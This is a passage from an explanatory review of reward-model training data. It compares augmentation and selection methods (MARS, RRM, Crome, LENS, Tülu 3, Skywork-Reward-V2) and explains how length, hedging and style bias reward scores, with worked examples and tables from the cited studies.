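Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same original pairs, random seeds and number of epochs for every method, but they don't report matching the number of training pairs or updates. With uniform augmentation, a budget of 2,000 gives each of the 1,000 pairs one paraphrase on each side, so the training set grows to 4,000 pairs in the first round. At a fixed number of epochs, the model gets about four times as many updates as it would without augmentation, so the gain could come from volume.

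Targeting can also increase the number of pairs. In an extreme case, half the pairs would receive four paraphrases each and the other half none. The 500 paraphrased pairs would grow to 4,500, and the 500 unchanged pairs would bring the total to 5,000. That is 25% more than uniform augmentation produces with the same number of paraphrases.

At the paper's setting of τ = 0.1, however, the allocation should be much more even. A pair with a margin of 2, which the model already ranks with 88% confidence, gets 82% as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of 0. A pair would need a margin of 23 to get only a tenth as many. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that high-confidence pairs receive little or no augmentation, but at this setting that would require very large margins. If the margins were ordinary, MARS and uniform augmentation used similar numbers of pairs and similar data, which would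 explain why their win rates were so close. In that case, the experiment may provide little evidence about how well stronger targeting would work.

### Why low margins might matter, and why they are risky

The paper's theoretical argument is about curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the model's parameters move away from their best values. Higher curvature makes those values easier to find. Each pair adds curvature in proportion to σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), a factor that also appears in the built-in consistency penalty above. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

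Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a result for reward models in which training changes only the weights on fixed features. Adding pairs increases the average curvature in every direction if the added pairs have small enough margins and vary enough in every direction in which the original pairs vary. The proof assumes that every original pair has a larger margin than every added pair. The researchers describe this as a simplification, and it can't be literally true because MARS makes the added pairs from original pairs with small margins.

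The theorem doesn't show that paraphrases are better than copies. Exact copies of low-margin pairs also have low margins, so if those pairs are varied enough, copying them raises the average curvature just as the theorem describes. The theorem therefore supports giving uncertain pairs more weight, which a developer could do without a paraphraser. Comparing MARS with a run that repeated low-margin pairs would have shown whether the new wording helps.

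Paraphrasing is also most likely to go wrong on low-margin pairs. Some pairs have a small margin because the reward model hasn't yet learned a clear difference between the responses, and more training on those is useful. Others have a small margin because the two responses are almost equally good. Annotators could easily disagree about these, and a slight change of wording could erase or reverse the difference. MARS filters out degenerate and very short paraphrases, but the paper doesn't describe a check that the chosen response is still better. Paraphrasing low-margin pairs more often could therefore multiply doubtful labels.

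The revised version of *MARS* (2026), now subtitled *Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling*, adds a step that uses semantic distance to increase the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, which may reduce this risk. The paper reports better results than existing methods on benchmarks including RewardBench and AlpacaEval. However, greater semantic distance doesn't guarantee a correct label, because making a response worse or changing its subject can also increase the distance.

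MARS also gives few paraphrases to pairs that the reward model ranks confidently but wrongly, because it ignores the sign of the margin and gives a pair at −5 the same share as a pair at 5. This helps if the label is a misclick, since the mistake isn't multiplied, but if the label is right, MARS does little to correct one of the model's worst errors. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang look for such errors more directly. They use the reward model to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, while trying to keep good responses good and bad ones bad. Their search can find failures that no existing pair contains, but it produces new responses instead of paraphrases, so any gain could come from the new content as well as from the targeting.

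## How do wording and style affect a reward model's judgements?

Varied wording in the training data helps only if wording would otherwise affect a reward model's scores in ways it shouldn't. It often does, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, the task and what changes in the text.

### The same solution at greater length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It was then told to rewrite the correct solution at greater length while keeping the same answer, and these rewrites averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one.

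| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% on the verbose ones reflects a bias toward length. The four newer models gave the long solutions lower scores. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues argue that this overcorrected. Padding is a fault, and a rewrite nearly three times as long has more room for mistakes, but a correct solution is still better than a wrong one.

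A short phrase can have a similar effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before short answers to questions from four benchmarks. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. When an answer was wrong, they also usually preferred it without the hedge. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time.

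### Do scores follow a language model's style?

Length is easy to count, but the style of a particular language model is harder to define. Fein and colleagues use the probabilities that language models give to text. A response in the manner of the Qwen models, for example, should be more probable under a Qwen model than under most others. For a language model m, they calculate

s_m = log P_m(response | prompt) / number of bytes

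Δs_m = s_m − median of the same quantity for the other language models

Dividing by bytes makes the figures comparable between language models that tokenize text differently. Subtracting the median removes the effect of anything that makes a text easy for all of them to predict, such as simple sentences. If a response has an s of −0.50 under one Qwen model and the median for the others is −0.56, Δs is 0.06, and the response is slightly Qwen-like.

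The researchers used 2,400 prompts with two responses each and ten language models. For every reward model, they measured the rank correlation between its scores and Δs_m. This correlation would be 0 if resemblance to language model m had no consistent relationship with the score. Its average size was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Squaring the correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in score rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for those individual models. With 4,800 responses, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

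The correlation may have causes other than a preference for style, though. Text that is probable under a good language model may be better text, in which case a perfect judge's scores would show a correlation too. The calculation also pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can score all answers about code higher than all poems. If a language model is also unusually good at predicting code, its Δs will correlate with the scores even if style has no effect on any ranking. Fein and colleagues measured the effect of length within prompts in another experiment, and doing the same for style would strengthen the evidence.

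### Why implicit reward models fail on paraphrases

The clearest failure on reworded text, described earlier, came from implicit reward models trained to prefer agreement. They ranked only about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly, while ordinary reward models ranked them all correctly. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of model calculates its score.

In an ordinary, or explicit, reward model, sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so an update that raises the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit reward model's score is the change in the response's log-probability since training began. Because probabilities must add up to 1, making one response more likely lowers the total probability of the others.

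Suppose a language model can reply only "Yes", "No", "Sure" or "Nope", each with a probability of 0.25, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No". If only the final layer changes, each update raises the raw output for "Yes", lowers the one for "No" by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the result when the output for "Yes" has risen from 0 to 2 and the output for "No" has fallen from 0 to −2.

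| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.776 | 1.13 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.014 | −2.87 |
| Sure | 0.25 | 0.105 | −0.87 |
| Nope | 0.25 | 0.105 | −0.87 |

"Sure" means the same as the preferred reply, but it has lost as much probability as "Nope", so the implicit reward model scores the two equally. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden states, the model's accuracy on responses absent from the training data stays at 50% however long training lasts.

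With longer responses it can fall below 50%, because words that could fill the same place compete with each other. Take one word from a chosen response and a different word from its paraphrase. If the hidden states at those two points are similar, the effect of an update on the paraphrase depends on a coefficient:

ρ = overlap − p − q

Here p is the probability of the paraphrase's word in the chosen response's context, q is the probability of the chosen response's word in the paraphrase's context, and the overlap measures how closely the language model's predictions in the two contexts agree. Suppose the language model expects "agree" or "support" in both contexts, with a probability of 0.5 each. The overlap is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so ρ is −0.5, and raising the score of "I agree" lowers the score of "I support it". If the two words were identical, the formula would have an extra 1, and ρ would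 be 0.5. In the same way, lowering the score of the rejected response "I disagree" raises the score of "I oppose it". Paraphrased disagreement therefore ends up with a higher score than paraphrased agreement.

Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy but could not produce a single correct route, so a model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them.

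The contrast is much weaker on more realistic data. The researchers pooled three versions of the UltraFeedback test responses: one paraphrased, one translated into French and one translated into Spanish. Ordinary reward models averaged 66.5% accuracy and implicit ones 60.2%. The ordinary models had lost more accuracy, 8.7 points compared with 4.4, but they had started higher. When the test moved from general chat to maths and code, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

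They also found that, after training on mathematical pairs, ordinary reward models scored 98.8% on RewardBench's maths comparisons and implicit ones scored 51.5%. This gap may not be decisive, because those comparisons contain the answer-format cue described in the previous section, which could have helped the ordinary models.

### A benchmark where rewording hardly mattered

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no effect from paraphrasing. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the person asking cared about. A language model wrote a chosen response that covered those points and a rejected one that avoided them. Human raters found both generally accurate and relevant, but for coverage of the personal points they gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

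Another language model then paraphrased every response, with instructions to keep the meaning and vary the vocabulary and syntax. Across six reward models, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the reward models' preferences persisted after the rewording.

This result warrants caution, partly because several of the accuracies on the original responses differ without explanation from those in the paper's main results. Skywork's 8B model, for example, has 62.0% in one place and an average of 68.5% in the other, a gap three times as large as the biggest effect of paraphrasing. The paper also doesn't measure how much each paraphrase differs from its original. It reports only that word overlap between the chosen and rejected responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344.

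Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify chosen responses from style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, and the other used five measures that included length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. But guessing would score 50%, and the six reward models averaged only 59.5% to 68.0% on the original responses. The results show that stylistic cues exist, but not that the reward models used them, because the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own labels. Stable accuracy after paraphrasing can't rule out reliance on such cues either, since a paraphrase can leave length and sentence count nearly unchanged.

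### Why the findings differ

A change in accuracy can hide many changed rankings, particularly when accuracy is low. Suppose rewording reverses a fraction f of a reward model's rankings, and right and wrong rankings are equally likely to be reversed. An accuracy of a then becomes

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

which is a drop of f(2a − 1). For the ordinary reward models on UltraFeedback, paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 68.7%, which implies that it reversed about 13% of rankings. The largest drop in Ma and colleagues' test, from 65.8% to 63.7%, implies about 7%. The two results are therefore closer than drops of 6.5 and 2.1 points suggest. At an accuracy of 50%, rewording could reverse any number of rankings without changing the accuracy at all.

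The effect of rewording also depends on the margin, the difference between the two responses' scores. If rewording added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the margin, it would reverse the ranking about 2% of the time for a pair with a margin of 2, and about 31% of the time for a pair with a margin of 0.5. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the chosen and rejected responses cover different points. A reward model without information about the person asking may still score one much higher, rightly or wrongly, and rewording will then seldom change the ranking. In UltraFeedback, the two responses often say similar things, so wording is more likely to determine which scores higher.

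The changes also differ in strength. Fein and colleagues made solutions nearly three times as long, while a paraphrase usually changes the length much less. Their measure of style is instead a correlation over thousands of responses, which can detect a tendency too weak to reverse many rankings.

### RRM: the same responses under other prompts

Style-swapped rewrites can break the link between style and quality in the training data, but they can also damage the content. RRM, a method Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2024, breaks that link without rewriting. It reassigns responses from the existing dataset to other prompts and labels them by relevance.

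Suppose the dataset contains the egg question and also "How do I keep rice from sticking?", with a bulleted chosen response and a plain rejected one. RRM could add these pairs:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | • Rinse: first • Simmer: covered | A is better |
| Rice | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | • Rinse: first • Simmer: covered | B is better |
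| Eggs | Stir the rice all the time. | • Rinse: first • Simmer: covered | Tie |

The first two rows contain the same two responses with opposite labels. No feature of the responses alone, such as bullets, length or a favourite phrase, can predict both labels, so the reward model has to compare each response with the prompt. This has the same effect as the style swap in the two-feature example, but with relevance in place of content. The developer doesn't need to know which surface cues the dataset contains.

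However, these pairs only train the reward model to prefer answers that are on topic. Under the egg prompt, even the three-minute answer ranks above any answer about rice. The model still has to learn from the original pairs that ten minutes is better than three.

### Crome: changing the content on purpose

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, is also meant to teach the finer distinctions. Its developers trained it on UltraFeedback and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter.

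1. Gemini identifies the qualities that matter in an answer to the question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of those qualities, with as little other change as possible. A version of the egg answer with worse accuracy might give the wrong time. The better version in each pair becomes the chosen response.
3. The developers place pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
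4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developers keep those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train the final reward model on the original pairs and the surviving new ones, a dataset about 3.5 times the original size.

The third step addresses a side effect of the second. When Gemini makes an answer less accurate, it may also make it shorter, and the reward model could then score the better version higher because it is longer. Under an unrelated question, both versions are equally useless but still differ in length. Labelling them a tie trains the reward model to ignore that difference in that context.

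The loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This loss is the average of the Bradley–Terry losses for the two possible labels, so it is lowest at a margin of 0, where it is 0.693. It rises to 1.127 at a margin of 2 or −2. The average loss is also lowest at 0 when two annotators disagree about a pair.

The developers compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, using three base models. They also trained pairwise models, which read both responses together and choose between them. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

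| Base model | Type | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley–Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

RRM beat standard training in all six settings, and Crome beat RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Much of Crome's advantage over RRM came from Safety, where it gained at least 6.5 points in every setting. On Chat Hard, it did better than RRM in three settings and worse in three.

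Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less sensitivity to style. The developers also tested the models on a reconstruction of reWordBench. In one set of runs, they used a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, instead of Gemini as Crome's rewriter.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.61 | 59.97 | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53 | 64.68 | 17.85 |
| Crome | 85.15 | 67.90 | 17.25 |

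RRM, which rewrites nothing, reduced the drop by 2.8 points, and Crome reduced it by only 0.6 points more. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on the altered text was already present on the original text. This makes sense because Crome's main addition is pairs that differ in content.

In best-of-N sampling, GPT-4 judged the responses that each reward model selected. With 32 candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 45% of comparisons with RRM's, lost 22% and tied the rest. Crome's result against the reward model with standard training was almost the same, 45% to 22%. This suggests that RRM's higher benchmark accuracy did little to improve the responses it selected, although there was no direct comparison between RRM and standard training.

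### Ties between paraphrases

Crome's developers also tried a tie label on other pairs, including an answer and its own paraphrase, which should differ only in form. When the two scores are close, the tie loss is approximately 0.693 + m²/8, where m is now the difference between them, so it works much like the consistency penalty that Wu and colleagues used.

For another kind, the rewriter changes the content of the rejected answer to match the chosen one but keeps the rejected answer's style. In the egg example, it would correct "three" to "ten". The original label would then be wrong, but labelling the pair a tie can teach the reward model not to prefer either style.

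Every kind of tie pair gave better average results than training on the content changes alone. Ties under unrelated questions had the highest average on RewardBench, and the corrected answers had the highest on reWordBench. Paraphrase ties did not have the highest average on either benchmark. The developers suggest two reasons. A paraphrase can change the content by accident, and the variation a paraphraser introduces may not resemble the differences in style that occur when a reward model is used.

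These comparisons are better evidence on the kind of variety than the comparison with standard training, because all of them include Crome's content changes. They still don't isolate the effect of volume, because leaving out the tie pairs shrinks the dataset unless other pairs replace them. RRM is a tougher baseline for Crome than standard training, because it also enlarges the dataset, though not necessarily by the same amount.

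### What if people prefer the style?

Crome's theory assumes that style has no effect on a response's true quality once the relevant content is fixed. But people sometimes prefer a response for its style, and a reward model that ignores style completely fails to learn that part of their preferences.

How much of a real preference the tie pairs remove depends on how strong the preference is and how many tie pairs there are. Suppose two answers have the same content and 70% of people prefer the one with bullets. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the developer adds an equal number of pairs that label the same comparison as a tie, the average target falls to 60% and the best margin falls to 0.41, about half its original size.

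Fein and colleagues' work on confidence provides evidence that a cue can be both misleading and informative. They attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version a reward model scored highest. Ideally, the model would prefer high confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first and lower confidence elsewhere, so they measured the correlation between its preferred confidence level and whether it ranked the correct answer first. They then looked for directions in the hidden states that corresponded to the confidence statements and subtracted them, partly or completely, without retraining the model.

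| Reward model | Unchanged | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal worked best for the first model, which had the weakest initial correlation. For the other two, it eliminated more than half of the useful relationship, while partial removal either helped or did no harm. The right amount of invariance therefore differs between reward models, even for the same cue.

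The same technique works well on length. Subtracting a direction for verbosity raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. Fein and colleagues wanted to prevent length from determining whether a right answer beats a wrong one, not to make scores independent of length in general. This narrower goal avoids most of the objection.

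Preferences also differ between people. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, no reward model exceeded 76% in any subject area without information about the person asking, but Gemini 3 Flash reached about 98% to 99% when it had a list of the points that person cared about. Those points mostly concern content, but tastes in style can vary in the same way. If half of a chatbot's users want bullets and half want paragraphs, a reward model that treats the two as equal matches the average preference but suits neither group. To suit both, it would need to know what each user wants, for example from an instruction in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a bulleted list, bullets are part of the correct answer and a rewriter should keep them.

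This objection applies less to ties under unrelated questions than to ties between paraphrases. Ties under unrelated questions teach the reward model that style can't make up for irrelevance, and a large enough model could learn that while still preferring the clearer of two relevant answers. But Crome scored 0.3 to 1.5 points lower than standard training on RewardBench's Chat category in all six settings. That is at most about five of the category's 358 comparisons, so the difference could be chance, but it could also reflect a small loss of legitimate style preferences.

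## Do new prompts and new responses help more than rewriting?

A reward model can learn things from new pairs that no rewrite of an old pair contains, but new pairs help only if their labels are reliable and they cover something the model hasn't yet learned. The evidence that new pairs beat rewrites is indirect, because none of the main experiments trains a model on paraphrases. These experiments compare new pairs with the original data, recombined pairs or smaller selections from the same data.

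### What new pairs can add

A thousand paraphrases of the egg pair would still contain only one kind of mistake, a wrong cooking time. A prompt about freezing rice adds another topic. A response that recommends boiling the egg until it floats adds another kind of mistake. A pair in which both responses give ten minutes but only one mentions cold water adds a smaller difference in quality.

New pairs can also bring new judgements. Suppose each annotator has an 80% chance of picking the more accurate of two answers about cooking times. If five annotators independently judge five similar pairs, one each, there is a 94% chance that most of the labels will favour the more accurate answer. If the developer instead writes five versions of one annotator's pair, all five share that annotator's label, and the chance stays at 80%.

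New prompts and responses usually cost more than rewrites because they need new labels. But if several responses to a prompt already have ratings, the developer can pair them in new ways at almost no cost.

### More prompts or more pairs per prompt?

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested new prompts and new pairings while developing a family of open language models. They trained with DPO and measured the results on benchmarks for skills such as maths, reading and chat.

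In the first experiment, the researchers increased the number of pairs, each with its own prompt, and several benchmark scores rose noticeably. The final training sets had over 270,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and over 330,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The second experiment kept the number of prompts at 64,000. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each, and the researchers paired those responses in more ways to make sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. Four responses can form six pairs, so the largest set contained nearly every possible pair. Training on it gave about the same average benchmark score as training on the smallest set, and scores fell slightly on DROP (a reading test), GSM8K (school maths) and AlpacaEval.

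The added pairs were new combinations of responses, and some of those responses would not have appeared in the smallest set. But the pairs added no prompts and probably no judgements, since UltraFeedback's existing ratings already determine which response in each pair is better. Using all six pairs also means that each response appears three times. Repeating responses across pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit when its developers shuffled the pairs, so overfitting may have cancelled any benefit from the extra responses here.

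Neither experiment tested a separate reward model. A separate model might make better use of the recombined pairs, because DPO's implicit reward model depends more on particular words.

New prompts didn't always help in *Tülu 3* either. Lambert and colleagues added three sets of synthetic pairs, aimed at maths, code and precise instruction-following. The instruction-following set helped, but the maths and code sets didn't improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score.

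That set shows how rewriting a *prompt* can create a new response with a known label. The researchers started with a constrained prompt, such as "Explain how to boil an egg in one sentence", and a response that met its constraints. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompt to relax one constraint, for example by allowing three sentences. A response to the relaxed prompt breaks the original constraint, so it can serve as the rejected response to the original prompt. This produced close to 20,000 pairs. Unlike a paraphrase, each pair adds a mistake that was not already in the data.

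### New responses with good and bad labels

Tao and colleagues enlarged a set of 1,000 pairs with newly written responses, and their experiment also shows how much labels matter. The base language model wrote several responses to each existing prompt. A reward model then ranked them, and the highest-ranked became the chosen response and the lowest-ranked the rejected one. This reward model had trained on over 100,000 pairs, so the enlarged set drew on far more human judgements than the original 1,000.

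The researchers also tried methods that label new responses without outside help. The table gives the average score of the responses each trained model picked.

| Source of the new labels | Original | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on over 100,000 pairs | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| The language model acting as judge | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| Scores from the reward model being improved | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
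| The likelihood of each response | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

At each size, all four methods used new responses and the same amount of data. At eight times the original size, the first and last rows differ by 0.61, which is more than the whole gain from the best labels. With likelihood-based labels, the new responses made the reward model worse than it was with the original 1,000 pairs.

Greater variety among the responses didn't always help. With four times the original amount of data, Tao and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the generated responses are. A temperature of 0.6 gave a score of 1.72, 1.0 gave 1.78 and 1.2 gave 1.63. The difference between 0.6 and 1.0 is small enough to be chance, but the drop at 1.2 suggests that more variety can make the comparisons less useful.

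### LENS: new pairs without new text

The method that Tao and colleagues propose, LENS, never writes a response. It works on embeddings:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
2. A variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learns to describe each embedding with 16 numbers. Its training also pushes the descriptions of chosen and rejected responses apart.
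3. LENS adds random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible variants and decodes them into new embeddings.
4. Every version of a chosen response forms a pair with every version of the rejected one.
5. A small reward model trains on the original and new embeddings.

The paper's headline comparison is at four times the original size, where LENS scored 1.96 and new text scored 1.78. (The main results table gives 1.94 for LENS, with an uncertainty of 0.06.) But the 1.78 score came from a reward model with every parameter trained, while LENS trained only a small network on fixed embeddings. The paper also reports the small network's score with new text, which allows a fairer comparison.

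| Reward model | Original pairs | 4×, new text | 4×, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters trained | 1.49 | 1.78 | – |
| Small network on fixed embeddings | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.96 |

With the same small network, new text added 0.19 and LENS added 0.53, so the mismatched comparison understates LENS's advantage. More training probably doesn't explain the gain. Training ran for up to 20 passes over the data and stopped early after five passes without improvement, so the network trained on the original pairs could also have trained for longer.

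Surprisingly, noise beat real responses labeled by a strong reward model, perhaps because the autoencoder's encoder has separate final layers for chosen and rejected responses. It therefore uses the label when it makes new embeddings, and may exaggerate whatever chosen responses have in common. When the researchers made both sides share those layers, the score fell to 1.47, barely above the 1.43 without augmentation. Most of the gain therefore depended on treating the two sides differently, not on variety alone.

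The amount of noise also mattered. The score was 1.96 at the usual noise variance of 0.01, but only 1.51 at a variance of 1 and 1.63 at 0.001. At 0.001, the new embeddings are close to reconstructions of the originals and add very little variety, yet they still raised the score by 0.20, more than a third of the full gain. This doesn't measure the effect of exact copies, because the reconstructions are imperfect and the encoder has already used the labels.

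The added pairs were mostly sound, since a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs ranked 93.9% of them in the same order as the originals. But LENS is no replacement for real data. Starting from 100 pairs, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real pairs without augmentation gave a score of 1.43. The real set was larger, though, at ten times the original 100 pairs compared with four times for LENS.

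### When volume helps

The strongest evidence that large numbers of new pairs can help comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained. As described earlier, unfiltered data barely helped, but filtered data improved the models. An early version of the project used a mixture of 16 million pairs, and the largest gains came in the final stage, which also added the most data. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the mixture), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

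The unfiltered data was just as new, and probably more varied, since filtering only removes pairs. The difference must therefore come from which pairs the researchers kept and how they labelled them. They also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that the filters had discarded, which adds no new text but improved the results at every stage. In the final version, a reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and one that also trained on swapped pairs averaged 88.6.

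A smaller experiment tested the effect of labelling. The researchers started with a reward model that scored 71.0 and added data that annotators had checked by one of three methods. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Written guidance on what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. Each method used a different subset of pairs, but reward models trained on the three subsets before the checks had scored within 0.6 points of one another, so better judgements explain most of the difference.

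How much more data helps also depends on the source of the pairs and the test. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters on increasing amounts of data from four datasets. Doubling the amount of data from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raised accuracy on held-out SafeRLHF pairs by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. This was the largest gain among the four datasets, and larger models gained less. On RewardBench, more data from the same source often left scores unchanged or lowered them, and training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave higher scores than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

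Shen and colleagues also found that reward models tolerated many wrong labels, which seems to conflict with the Skywork results. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. At the lower end, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Still, random flips do less damage than one might expect. If everyone prefers one response and 30% of the labels are flipped, the best margin is smaller than it should be, but the ranking is still right. Random mistakes average out with enough new pairs, but systematic ones, such as a judge's preference for long responses, don't. Large collections of machine-labelled pairs are likely to contain many systematic mistakes, which could explain why the extra Skywork data needed filtering.

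Shen and colleagues also tested one kind of diversity at a fixed training-set size. They compared random pairs with pairs whose two responses were relatively dissimilar (cosine similarity below 0.8). The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

### Can a tenth of the data replace the whole?

If some pairs are much more useful than others, a small selection might do as well as the full dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained reward models on 10% of the pairs in each of four datasets. They used a language model already trained with DPO to compute an implicit margin for every pair, then kept the pairs with the smallest margins. MARS uses a similar idea to select pairs for paraphrasing.

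The researchers compared this with a random 10% and with two methods that select for diversity. ZIP chooses text that is hard to compress, which favours varied vocabulary and patterns. DiverseEvol chooses examples whose embeddings are as far as possible from those already selected. All the reward models used the same small base model, Gemma-2-2B, and the table gives their overall accuracy on RewardBench.

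| Dataset | Random 10% | ZIP 10% | DiverseEvol 10% | Smallest margins 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 68.8 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 71.9 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 70.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 73.9 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

The full column is 1.3 to 6.2 points higher than the random column, which shows the effect of having ten times as many different pairs from the same source. The first three columns show the effect of diversity at a fixed size, as the half-data experiment did for DPO. ZIP beat random selection by about 1 to 3 points, and DiverseEvol beat it by up to 1.7. Many of these differences are close to the benchmark's standard error of about 0.8 points, but both methods beat random selection on all four datasets. Choosing more varied pairs therefore seems to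 help reward models. Both methods scored lower than training on all the pairs on Skywork and UltraFeedback, but ZIP matched the full dataset on SHP and slightly beat it on RLHFlow.

The smallest-margin selection beat the full dataset only on SHP. It surpassed full-data training in 11 of 20 reward-model results, counting four categories and a total for each dataset, although Qi and colleagues write that it does so in over 67.5% of cases. The largest loss was in Reasoning on the Skywork data, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the smallest-margin 10%. The other 10% subsets, including the random one, scored 63% to 64%, so volume mattered a lot there. On SHP, accuracy peaked at 71.1% with 15% of the pairs and stayed between 69.8% and 70.8% with larger shares.

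Selecting a tenth of a dataset saves computation but not annotation, because the method needs every pair's label to compute its margin. It also relies on a model already trained on other preference data. A developer with only 1,000 pairs can't assume that 100 of them would be enough.

### Strong preferences or subtle ones?

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, presented at the AAAI conference, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite selection. They argue for keeping pairs with large margins and against "diversity", by which they mean variation in the strength of the preference, whatever the topics or wording. A dataset is diverse in this sense if one response is far better in some pairs and only slightly better in others.

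The researchers first trained a reward model on part of HH-RLHF and used it to measure the margin on each training pair. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest margins, on random subsets, or on all the pairs. They used each new reward model to train a language model with PPO, and GPT-4 compared the language models' responses with the chosen responses in the test data.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest margins | Share kept (largest margins) |
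|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

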